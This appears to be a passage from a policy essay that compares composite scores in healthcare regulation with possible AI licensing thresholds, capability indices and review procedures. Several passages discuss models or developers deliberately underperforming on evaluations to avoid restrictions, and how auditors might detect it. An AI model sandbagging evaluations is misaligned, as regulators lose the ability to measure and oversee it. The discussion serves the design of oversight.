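MELD is compensatory, meaning that a good creatinine result offsets a bad bilirubin result. This does little harm because both tests help predict whether the patient will die soon, and a patient with healthy kidneys is less likely to. By contrast, an AI model's hacking and biology scores are evidence about different events.

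The United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the American waiting list, adopted MELD in 2002. Until then, priority had depended partly on doctors' subjective descriptions, time spent waiting and, for the most urgent category, being in intensive care. The economist Jason Snyder later found that transplant centres used intensive care much less once it no longer moved their patients up the list, especially where several centres competed, so some of the patients placed there before the change had presumably not needed it.

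*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) credits MELD with reducing deaths on the waiting list, and cites a further fall of 27% after officials added blood sodium to the formula in 2016. Before-and-after comparisons can't fully separate the effect of a new formula from that of better medical care. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that the older versions of the score became less accurate as the causes of liver disease changed. Researchers can still test every version because death within three months is clearly defined and happens often enough, but an AI agency couldn't check its weights in this way.

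Even MELD can be gamed. The score treats dialysis as a creatinine of 4, so falsely reporting dialysis for a patient whose creatinine is 1 adds 13 points. In 2012, German investigators found that doctors at several hospitals had manipulated patients' records, in some cases by reporting dialysis that never took place.

### Women, tumours and exceptions

Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have worse kidney function than a man with the same creatinine level. Di Napoli and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowers women's MELD liver-allocation scores by up to 2.4 points. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* examined 25,943 German patients on the waiting list between 2003 and 2017. Women's transplant rate was 11% below men's before Germany adopted MELD and 23% below afterwards.

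The American network introduced a new version, MELD 3.0, in July 2023. It gives every woman 1.33 extra points, caps creatinine at 3 and adds albumin, a protein made by the liver. The effect of one test can also depend on another. Each unit of sodium below 137 adds 0.82 points when bilirubin is 1, but only 0.27 when bilirubin is 10. When researchers compared a patient who died within 90 days with one who didn't, MELD 3.0 gave the patient who died the higher score 86.9% of the time, against 86.2% for its predecessor.

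That is a small gain, and a simulation predicted only 62 fewer deaths (7,788 instead of 7,850). Di Napoli and colleagues compared real patients before and after the change and concluded that it had not closed the gap between the sexes. Six-month survival on the list went from 92.9% to 92.3% for women and from 93.9% to 92.8% for men. The raw gap almost halved, but only because survival fell more for men than for women, and a change that small could easily be chance. The two periods also differed in length, although the paper describes them as equal.

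The formula causes only part of the problem. In the German data, the biggest obstacle for women was their height, because many donated livers are too large for a small patient. Even a score that predicted every death correctly could therefore leave short women waiting longer.

The formula also understates some patients' need for a transplant. Someone with a small liver tumour can have nearly normal blood tests, yet the tumour may grow until a transplant no longer helps. Such patients can receive exception points, which put them on the same scale as everyone else. The right number of points is harder to set than the weights on the blood tests. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* cites evidence that cancer patients with exception points did better after transplants than other patients, and warns against overcorrecting. Exceptions also widened the gap between the sexes because German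 men received them at a rate 61% higher than women did. Part of the reason is that liver cancer is more common in men.

The MELD score leaves out age. Among patients with a score above 34, about 65% of those aged 65 and over survived six months on the waiting list, compared with 87.5% of those aged 18 to 35. Di Napoli and colleagues call the omission unethical. Including age would make the score better at predicting deaths, but it would also send more livers to people who have fewer years left to benefit from them, and data on deaths can't settle whether that is fair.

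### Penalties for the worst quarter

Health authorities use other scores to penalize hospitals, and the evidence for those scores is much weaker. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance for older Americans, scores hospitals on infections and injuries that patients get during their stay. According to *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, the score averages six measures. Five track infections, the sixth is a composite of patient safety indicators that officials calculate from billing data, and none covers deaths or readmissions.

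Since October 2014, the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals have lost 1% of their Medicare revenue. A hospital that receives $300 million a year from Medicare loses $3 million, whether it has the worst score in the country or is barely in the bottom quarter. Because the penalty depends on rank, a quarter of hospitals lose money even if all of them have improved.

*Measurement matters* reviews evidence on whether the penalty identifies unsafe hospitals. Early evaluations reported fewer of these complications overall, but more recent studies found no clear link between penalties and poor care. In one study, penalised hospitals had more quality accreditations, offered more advanced services and did better on other measures. Major teaching hospitals were also more likely to be penalised. These hospitals may treat sicker patients, or look harder for infections and so find more.

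Another study found that CMS gave different scores to hospitals whose performance was statistically the same. Chance alone can produce different scores when the counts are small. A hospital with an expected four bloodstream infections a year will have seven or more in about one year out of nine, even if its care doesn't change.

Hospitals' scores also differ from one aspect of quality to another. *High-Performing and Low-Performing Hospitals Across Medicare Value-Based Payment Programs* covers 2,725 hospitals that took part in all three of Medicare's payment schemes in 2020. Only 74 did badly in all three, and only 87 did well in all three.

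The programme may still have been worthwhile, since fear of even a poorly targeted penalty can lead every hospital to improve hand hygiene. A licensing trigger couldn't be justified this way, because its purpose is to identify particular models.

### A cap on the stars

CMS also publishes an overall rating of one to five stars to help patients choose a hospital. Coronis Health's *2026 OPPS Final Rule Quality Programs* lists its five groups of measures as safety, mortality, readmissions, patient experience, and timely and effective care. The first four normally count for 22% each and the last for 12%. Good results in the other groups can therefore hide a serious safety problem. If a hospital is 1.5 standard deviations below average on safety and one above average on everything else, its weighted score is 0.22 × (−1.5) + 0.78 × 1 = 0.45, well above average.

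In November 2025, CMS (2025) announced a two-stage fix. Hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety can no longer receive five stars, and in future years they will automatically lose a star. According to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*, the agency estimated from 2024 data that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 out of 2,847 hospitals, and the automatic deduction would have lowered the ratings of 459.

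The cap is therefore mostly symbolic, since a hospital with dismal safety results can keep four stars. The deduction does more to stop strong results elsewhere from offsetting poor safety, but an unsafe hospital that would otherwise earn five stars still gets four. Both stages also depend on a safety score that includes many of the same infection measures as the penalty programme. When one component can cap or lower the whole rating, errors in that component do more harm.

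### Transplant centres that avoided risk

The sanction was harsher for transplant centres, which could lose Medicare's approval and with it much of their income. *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (Federal Register, 2007) set standards for their patients' results. For each centre, a statistical model predicted how many patients would die or lose the new organ within a year, given the condition of the patients and the organs. A centre broke the standard if its deaths or organ losses exceeded the prediction by more than three and by more than 50%, and chance was an unlikely explanation (a probability below 5%).

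Suppose the model predicts six deaths at a centre and ten occur. The excess is four and the ratio is 1.67, but the probability of at least ten deaths by chance is about 8%, so the centre passes. With an eleventh death, the probability drops to about 4% and the centre fails. Requiring all three conditions for a failure protected small centres from bad luck, but it also meant that one patient's death could decide the result for a centre near the threshold.

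Centres could protect themselves by choosing patients and organs more cautiously. Suppose a frail patient has an 80% chance of surviving the year with a transplant and 60% without one, so the operation is clearly worthwhile for the patient. If the model doesn't account for frailty and predicts 90% survival with a transplant, the centre is judged as if the patient's risk of death were 10%, when it is actually 20%. But if the centre turns the patient away and the patient dies, the death doesn't count against its transplant results.

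Several studies suggest that centres responded in this way. Jesse Schold and colleagues found in 2013 that kidney centres with low ratings later performed fewer transplants, while other centres performed more. Natasha Dolgin and colleagues found in 2016 that, after the rule took effect, centres removed more liver patients from their waiting lists as too sick. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* links the focus on short-term survival to centres' reluctance to accept less-than-ideal kidneys.

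The evidence on wasted organs is more mixed. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* reports that American centres discarded 17.3% of the kidneys recovered between 2000 and 2015. Some of these were probably good, because recipients of the other kidney from the same donor did well. By one estimate, centres following French practice would have used 62% of the discarded kidneys. However, the use of a wider range of donors could explain over 80% of the rise in discards between 1987 and 2015, which leaves a limited role for any rule.

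According to *Associations Among Different Domains of Quality Among US Liver Transplant Programs*, one-year survival among patients who received a transplant rose from about 82% in 1992 to 92% in 2020. Much of that period preceded the 2007 rule, and better medicine and more cautious selection would both raise survival. By 2020, 95% of liver programmes had survival rates within 7% of the average, so survival alone had become a poor way to tell them apart.

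In September 2019, CMS dropped the outcome requirement for transplant centres seeking re-approval. Relias Media's *CMS Publishes Final Rules to Reduce Regulatory Paperwork Burdens* reported the agency as saying that the requirement might have led centres to avoid certain patients and leave many organs unused. The change was also part of a wider campaign to reduce regulatory burdens, described in CMS's *Omnibus Burden Reduction (Conditions of Participation) Final Rule* (2019), so it doesn't prove that officials found the evidence conclusive.

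The national transplant network still uses survival of the transplanted organ to select centres for review by other specialists. *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance* (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes separate survival measures for the first 90 days and the rest of the first year. The network now also tracks how often centres accept organs and how many patients die waiting, so a centre that turns away difficult cases may no longer look good on every measure.

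### Targets and terror in England

In England, the government used a broader composite from 2001. It gave each National Health Service (NHS) trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other services, between zero and three stars. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how about 50 kinds of targets fed into that rating. A small group of "key targets", mostly on waiting times, mattered most. Managers of low-scoring trusts faced public shaming and possible dismissal, while successful trusts got more freedom.

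Reported performance improved dramatically, but checks on the figures raised doubts.

| Target | Reported result | What checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spend no more than four hours in the emergency department | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004/05, trusts reported 96% within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients agreed |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999/2000; the worst reached nearly 70% by 2002/03 | A third of services had "corrected" response times to below eight minutes |
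| No long waits for planned admission | Almost nobody waiting over a year by March 2003 | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings, and 10%, 16% and 22% of their patients, respectively, were still waiting over a year in March 2003. That comparison and evidence that patients liked the shorter waits in emergency departments suggest that some of the gains were real.

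Some hospitals met targets at patients' expense. Some kept people in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival. To meet a target for admitting patients to a bed within 12 hours, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The theory of gaming predicts this behaviour when a reward covers only part of the work.

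The stars were also a poor guide to aspects of performance they didn't measure. A three-star trust could contain a scandalously bad clinical service, and a zero-star trust an excellent one. One study found no relationship between the quality of a hospital's adult intensive care and its stars. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood concluded that performance seemed to have improved, but that nobody knew how genuine the gains were or how much other services had suffered as a result. The data had not been systematically audited, although the trusts supplied much of it themselves.

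The government abandoned the star ratings after 2005, but rankings returned 20 years later. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* explains that officials place each trust in one of four segments and rank trusts within a segment by average score. Trusts at the top may receive more freedom, and those with persistently poor results face prompt intervention. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, describes the measures as mainly short-term and operational, with a "financial override" that keeps a trust in deficit out of the top two segments, however good its care. Finances therefore have the kind of special influence on the result that American officials gave to safety.

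NHS England warns that averages can mislead. In its example, a trust with very uneven results could rank anywhere from third to 90th. When the first tables appeared in September 2025, Danielle Jefferies of the King's Fund, a health think tank, objected that "a single ranking cannot give the public a meaningful understanding" of a hospital, as *Best and worst-performing NHS trusts in England named in new league tables* reported. NHS England's latest tables, published on 10 September 2026, still include an overall rank alongside results for individual measures.

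### Why the FDA does not add it up

Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the health decision that most resembles a licence to release a product. The agency approves a new drug only if it finds that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Some critics wanted the agency to assign weights to benefits and risks and calculate the answer. The FDA refused in its *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), calling the judgements behind such weights "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary".

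The agency objected mainly that a model would hide those judgements from people trying to understand a decision. It also thought such models suit yes-or-no choices, whereas it can approve a drug for fewer patients, at a lower dose, with a stronger warning or on condition of further studies. A total score just below a threshold doesn't show which of these would solve the problem.

Reviewers instead fill in a table with four rows: the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks with the ways to manage them. For each row they set out the evidence and uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. A side effect can be acceptable in a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment but unacceptable in one for a mild complaint. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) allows companies to submit analyses that combine benefits and risks,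 which may inform a decision but don't determine it.

Angelis and Phillips, in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*, argue for going further because people can hold only a handful of facts in mind and simple weighted sums usually predict better than experts. Experts did better in only about 5% of the 136 studies that compared the two. In trials at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), four to six specialists could build a full model for a drug in six hours. One such model helped European regulators resolve their differences over a lupus drug. Another, for overactive bladder, ranked two drugs below a placebo because their side effects outweighed their modest benefits. One of the two has run similar modelling workshops for drug companies, but the examples are still useful.

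The 136 studies mostly support scores like MELD, which can be checked against later outcomes. No later outcome can show how much pain relief is worth a given risk of stroke. But reviewers who don't write down their weights still use them, and a model lets them test whether their disagreement about weights changes the decision. If every plausible set of weights favours approval, they can stop arguing about the weights. FDA officials have since become more open to using models this way. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, one official said that formal methods might help with the agency's most challenging decisions, and another warned that a model is no better than its data.

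### When diabetes or death counts as one result

Drug approval does use composites earlier, in clinical trials. A composite endpoint counts a patient as soon as any one of several events happens, such as death, a heart attack or a hospital admission. More patients then have a counted event, so a smaller or shorter trial can detect an effect. But each event counts the same, however severe it is.

The DREAM trial, published in 2006, shows how much a composite endpoint can hide. In the trial, 5,269 adults at risk of diabetes received either rosiglitazone or a placebo, and the main endpoint was "diabetes or death". That endpoint occurred in 306 people on the drug and 686 on the placebo. Almost all of the difference came from diabetes, which developed in 280 people on the drug and 658 on the placebo. Deaths were nearly equal, at 30 and 33. Heart failure, which the endpoint left out, affected 14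 people on the drug and two on the placebo.

This pattern is common. In 2007, Ignacio Ferreira-González and colleagues reviewed 114 heart disease trials and found that treatments reduced the least important events by 33% but deaths by only 8%. Milder events were also more frequent, so they tended to dominate the composite even though nobody had weighted them more heavily.

The simplest remedy is to report each event separately, which the FDA recommends. Another is the win ratio, which Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed in 2012. It compares each treated patient with each untreated one, first on who died sooner and then, if that doesn't settle the comparison, on the next most serious event, such as a hospital admission. If the treated patient does better in 3,000 pairs and worse in 2,000, the win ratio is 1.5. Milder events can still decide most pairs when deaths are rare, so readers need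 the separate results as well. The method also works only if doctors can agree on an order of severity.

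## Which decisions could a score be allowed to trigger?

Bank and health officials attached very different consequences to their scores, and AI officials can likewise choose what a score triggers. They have at least five designs to choose from, some of which don't need a composite score.

| Design | What counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| General index as a limit | One composite score | Restrictions on the developer |
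| General index for screening | One composite score | Specialists test the model |
| Domain thresholds | Any one of several separate results | A licence application or stronger safeguards |
| Listed criteria | Officials' judgement of a list of facts | Legal duties for the model |
| Rules for companies | Spending or revenue | Legal duties for the whole company |

### A general index as a legal limit

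In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested the most direct use of a general index, in its proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. One option would require each leading company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would check the split. The government would measure the companies' models with something like the ECI, ideally including some private benchmarks, and adjust the percentages based on the scores. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 of them to improve its models. If scores rose faster than officials wanted, they could raise the customers' share to 73%, which would leave 20,000 chips for that work.

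A general score suits this job better than it suits licensing. Officials want to control the overall pace of progress, which is roughly what the index measures, and they can correct a mistaken adjustment after the next measurement. Percentages that apply to every leading company also leave less room for favouritism than decisions about single models.

The main objection is that pace doesn't directly measure danger. The AI Futures Project calls pace an imperfect proxy and suggests focusing the measure on risky abilities such as automating AI research, which would make it closer to a domain test. Companies would also want low scores so they could keep more chips for research. The group thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the models further on research tasks and having AI systems review the company's work. This is plausible if auditors have the same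 access as an employee, but much less plausible for an agency that has a model for only a week.

Another option is to cap the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research. The cap could be an ECI score, but the group prefers a simpler rule that would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, a nine-month delay equals about 10.5 points. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same delay would equal 21 points, while a fixed gap of 10.5 points would delay research models by only four and a half months. The age rule therefore becomes stricter when progress speeds up, and it doesn't require a benchmark.

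### When ordinary models passed the line

An earlier attempt to put a benchmark score into licensing law was out of date from the start. The Center for AI Policy (2023), then a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed federal licences for "frontier AI". A model would need a licence if it met any of several criteria, including a score of 70% on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU. The 70% figure was chosen because Llama 2, then the best downloadable model, scored 68.9%. The group saw little point in licensing weaker models when people could already use Llama 2.

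Ordinary models had already passed the licensing line. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model scored about 70%, and that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 scored higher. One commenter called these versions "laughably far from threats". MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so Llama 2 was about 150 correct answers short of the line. By June 2024, Google was reporting 71.3% for a version of its Gemma 2 model small enough to run on a good home computer.

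The group replied that the definition only determined which models the authority could examine. The group had deliberately set the line well below the level of catastrophe, and a fast-track exemption would release clearly harmless models. Critics answered that an authority with thousands of applications would either obstruct everyone or approve everything. One of them searched a popular website for Llama 2 and found 3,276 models. Even at one working day per model, reviewing them all would take one person about 13 years.

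The Center for AI Policy soon dropped another criterion, based on the amount of training data, and promised to exempt existing downloadable models. It also planned a lower tier in which developers would only have to report their models. These changes moved the proposal from licensing towards screening.

In May 2024 the California Senate passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model likely to perform as well on common general benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with that much computing power. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that lawmakers added this clause so that the law would still work when developers could build equally capable models with less computing power. But nobody had released a model above 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so developers would have had nothing to compare their models with. After complaints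 that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the benchmark clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill that September.

### Where testing should start

If a high score only leads to an examination, the agency can afford many more false alarms. How many depends on the costs of the two errors. Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, which here means an unnecessary examination. If q is the chance that a model is dangerous, leaving it alone costs 20q on average, and examining it costs 1 − q. Examination is therefore the cheaper choice when:

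20q > 1 − q, or q > 1/21

So the agency should examine any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous.

To turn that chance into a score, suppose a model is dangerous if its true score is 60 or more, the test has a standard error of 3 points, and the agency considered every true score equally likely before the test (a flat prior). The plausible true scores then form a bell curve around the measured score. There is a 4.8% chance that the true score is more than 1.67 standard errors above the measured one, so the agency should start examining models at a measured score of 60 − 1.67 × 3, or about 55.

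| Measured score | Chance that the model is dangerous | Average cost of leaving it alone | Average cost of examining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 4.8% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 57 | 16% | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 50% | 10 | 0.50 |

The ratio of 20 is a political judgement, but the line isn't very sensitive to it. If a miss is judged 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the line falls only to 53. If the ratio stays at 20 but the standard error is 6 instead of 3, the line falls to 50. An agency may therefore gain more from making the test more precise than from debating the ratio at length.

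The line also depends on the assumption of a flat prior. If true scores average 45 with a standard deviation of 10, a high result is more likely to be partly luck, and the line rises to about 56. Deliberate underperformance lowers the line. If developers can hide five points undetected, the agency has to start at 50 instead of 55.

The calculation assumes that the score measures the danger. Even a carefully calculated lower threshold on a general index won't catch a specialised hacking model that scores 30. This is the main objection to the design, and the agency would need another way to find these models, for example a short hacking test for every new release.

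### Why blocking a release needs a different line

Wrongly blocking a product does much more damage than an unnecessary examination. Suppose a wrongful block does 10 units of damage and a miss still does 20. The agency should then block a model only when 20q is greater than 10(1 − q), meaning that q, the chance of danger, is above one in three. If the score were the only evidence, the threshold would be about 58.7.

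But the agency can examine the model before it decides. Suppose the examination flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A model that scores 55 starts with odds of about 1 to 20 of being dangerous. A flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 20, or a 31% chance. That is still slightly too low to justify a block. If a second, independent and equally accurate examination also flags the model, the chance rises to 80%. If the first examination doesn't flag the model, the chance of danger falls to about 0.6%.

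The agency could delay the release while it waits for the second result. If an unnecessary delay does two units of harm, a chance of danger above 1 in 11 would justify one, so the first alarm would be enough. A score of 55 justifies an examination, one alarm justifies a delay, and two alarms justify a block. Before blocking a release, officials should ask whether better safeguards would remove the danger, since a block is harder to justify if the developer can fix the problem.

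Uncertainty about danger lowers the examination threshold to 55, but uncertainty about safeguards raises the threshold for permission. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that in safety-critical uses, the lower end of a system's margin of error should have to clear each minimum. With a minimum safeguard score of 60, a standard error of 3 and 95% confidence, a system would need a measured score of about 65.

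### A separate threshold for each hazard

Domain thresholds keep weakness in biology from cancelling out strength in hacking, and leading developers already use similar thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies' policies name abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research, and prescribe stronger security and safeguards as models approach the thresholds. Separate results also let the government match its response to the hazard and tell the developer which result triggered that response.

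Several proposals from 2026 would base deployment decisions on separate results. Saparning would score each system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and would require a sufficient score on all five for high-risk uses. The proposal defines risk and effects on third parties as amounts of harm, so this rule works only if a high score on those two means little harm. Saparning also allows conditional approval, for example with a human veto, which a single pass mark on a total score would not.

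In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose pass-or-fail checks before any scoring. Their proposal grew out of a global bank's comparison of ten AI products. A product that gave users the wrong permissions or kept incomplete records would be excluded, and only the remaining products would get a weighted score. This order makes sense for a licence too, although a licensing agency might not need the score, because it doesn't have to choose a winner.

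The bank's results also show that separate scores can fail to provide separate evidence. Staff rated each product on nine qualities, including memory, planning and ease of use, after watching demonstrations. Eight of the nine ratings had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues suspect that a good demonstration raised all the ratings. An agency that wants separate evidence about hacking and biology should therefore use different tests for each, and preferably different testers.

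In robotics, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, go further and tie each permission to one robot, one type of task and one site. A care-home robot that is physically able to give a resident insulin should still refuse and call a nurse if it isn't authorized to give it. Their example for one level of independence requires at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. They admit that these figures have no empirical validation. Permission this narrow would suit an AI system that runs a hospital's equipment, but would be hard to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for unrelated tasks.

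The main objection to domain thresholds is that developers may stop looking for dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers have a perverse incentive not to investigate or disclose a model's dangerous properties if legal duties depend on them. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring the same tests of every large developer and treating a model with a missing result as having crossed the threshold. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), which rates how close AI projects are to practical use, caps each rating by the project's weakest area but lowers it only for known weaknesses and ignores missing information. That may be fine for other purposes, but a licensing agency that did the same would reward developers for withholding information.

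### A list of criteria without weights

The EU's AI Act is more flexible. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, even if the model falls below the computing threshold. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, but the Act doesn't assign them weights. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* counts seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

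This lets officials consider combinations that a formula would handle badly. A model with average benchmark results might deserve attention because half of Europe's hospitals use it, and another because it is extremely good at hacking, even if few people have access to it yet. Developers also can't avoid designation by scoring two points lower on an unimportant test.

The main objection is that a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model qualifies. Officials still weigh the criteria against each other, but they don't write the weights down. They could treat two similar models differently, and a court would have trouble telling whether they had a good reason. Publishing decisions would help, because developers could compare their models with earlier cases.

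American chemicals law uses another test that needs no weights. The Toxic Substances Control Act has special requirements for any substance that isn't on a federal list of known chemicals. An AI agency could similarly examine models that differ from all earlier ones and relax the requirements as it became familiar with such models. It would need some way to judge similarity, and a composite score would be a poor one because very different models can get the same score. With equal weights, model X, which is expert at hacking, scores 55, but so would a model that scored 55 on every test.

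### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid model thresholds almost entirely. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. Because planned spending counts, a company would know its duties before it trained a model, which wouldn't be possible with a capability score.

They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. The law can approve each drug separately because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank becomes badly managed. An AI company could similarly let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee had sabotaged its safety systems, and no test of a finished model would reveal either failure.

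Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Together, the two could be dangerous even if neither would cross a threshold alone. A rule that applies to the whole company can cover both.

This design's weakness is that spending is only loosely related to danger. A small company could spend $5 million adapting a downloadable model for hacking and stay far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other rules will sometimes be necessary, and they mainly want to cover new risks from the most advanced developers. They also leave open which duties the rule should trigger. If one is to prove that a new model is safe to release, somebody still has to measure the model. So their rule can determine who must test, but not which products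 may go on sale.

### Who may revise the index?

Proposals for AI laws often leave measurement until last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal was much more specific about overriding other laws than about thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. If a law relies on a composite score, those details largely determine what it does, so whoever can change them has much of the power.

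In the United States, Congress could write the index into a statute or let an agency define it. An agency can usually act faster, but it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says this process takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If a change took 18 months and the best models kept gaining 14 ECI points a year, they would gain 21 points before the new line took effect. Agencies can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip exports to China.

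Congress would also have to say clearly what the agency may define. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The department won because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If a statute now covered "highly capable" models without saying who defines the term, a judge could decide whether an ECI of 160 was high enough. LawAI, a legal research group, adds that defining frontier AI could count as a "major question", on which an agency needs clear authority from Congress.

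An explicit power can still be too narrow. The final version of SB 1047 would have let an agency change the computing threshold but not replace it with a capability test. A later California law, SB 53, gives officials even less freedom. Lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The state's technology department instead makes annual recommendations to the legislature. This gives elected politicians more control, but each change needs a new law.

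A sensible policy would let the agency replace leaked or faulty questions quickly, but require public notice before it changed the weights, the aggregation rule or the threshold. The agency should also publish existing models' scores under the old and new methods, to show which products the change would bring under the law.

### Private maintainers

The best-known capability index, the ECI, belongs to a private research group, Epoch AI. If a law had referred to "the current ECI", Epoch AI's November change of method would have changed developers' legal duties without any public procedure. An agency could avoid this by naming a specific version in its rules and adopting later versions only after its own review. It would also need a copy of the data and software in case Epoch AI lost its funding or closed the project.

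*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers that choose to take part. Those developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private specialists might update their tests much faster than a federal agency. But if certifiers compete for customers, developers can choose the easiest one, and the protection from lawsuits makes an undeserved certificate more harmful. The government would need to retest some certified developers itself and withdraw its authorisation from careless certifiers.

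### Reasons, appeals and secret criteria

A developer that needs a licence should be able to find out why. The total score alone is a poor explanation, but if it is a weighted average, the agency can show how many points came from each area. With the cyber-heavy weights, 36.8 of X's 62.4 points come from cyber, 11.6 from office work, 8 from AI research and 6 from biology. The ECI is harder to explain this way because a model's score also depends on how other models did on the same benchmarks.

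The type of score also affects what developers can appeal. X's developer could avoid the licence by proving that its office-work score was 13 points too high, even though nobody wanted to license X for its office work. With a separate cyber threshold, the developer would have to challenge the cyber result. People who didn't run the original test should hear the appeal and be able to order a new test. Appeals over release licences would also need a short deadline, because a model can lose much of its commercial value while its developer waits.

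Classified criteria make most of these protections difficult. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, expects the process under Executive Order 14409 to work as a classified intelligence function, not through public rulemaking. The think tank IAPS notes that the order doesn't list the factors that determine whether a model is covered. Even if the test questions stay secret, the government could publish the threshold, the expected error rates, and the number of models above the threshold. If the government ever used the test to block releases, Congress could also let judges and the developers' security-cleared lawyers inspect the questions and results.
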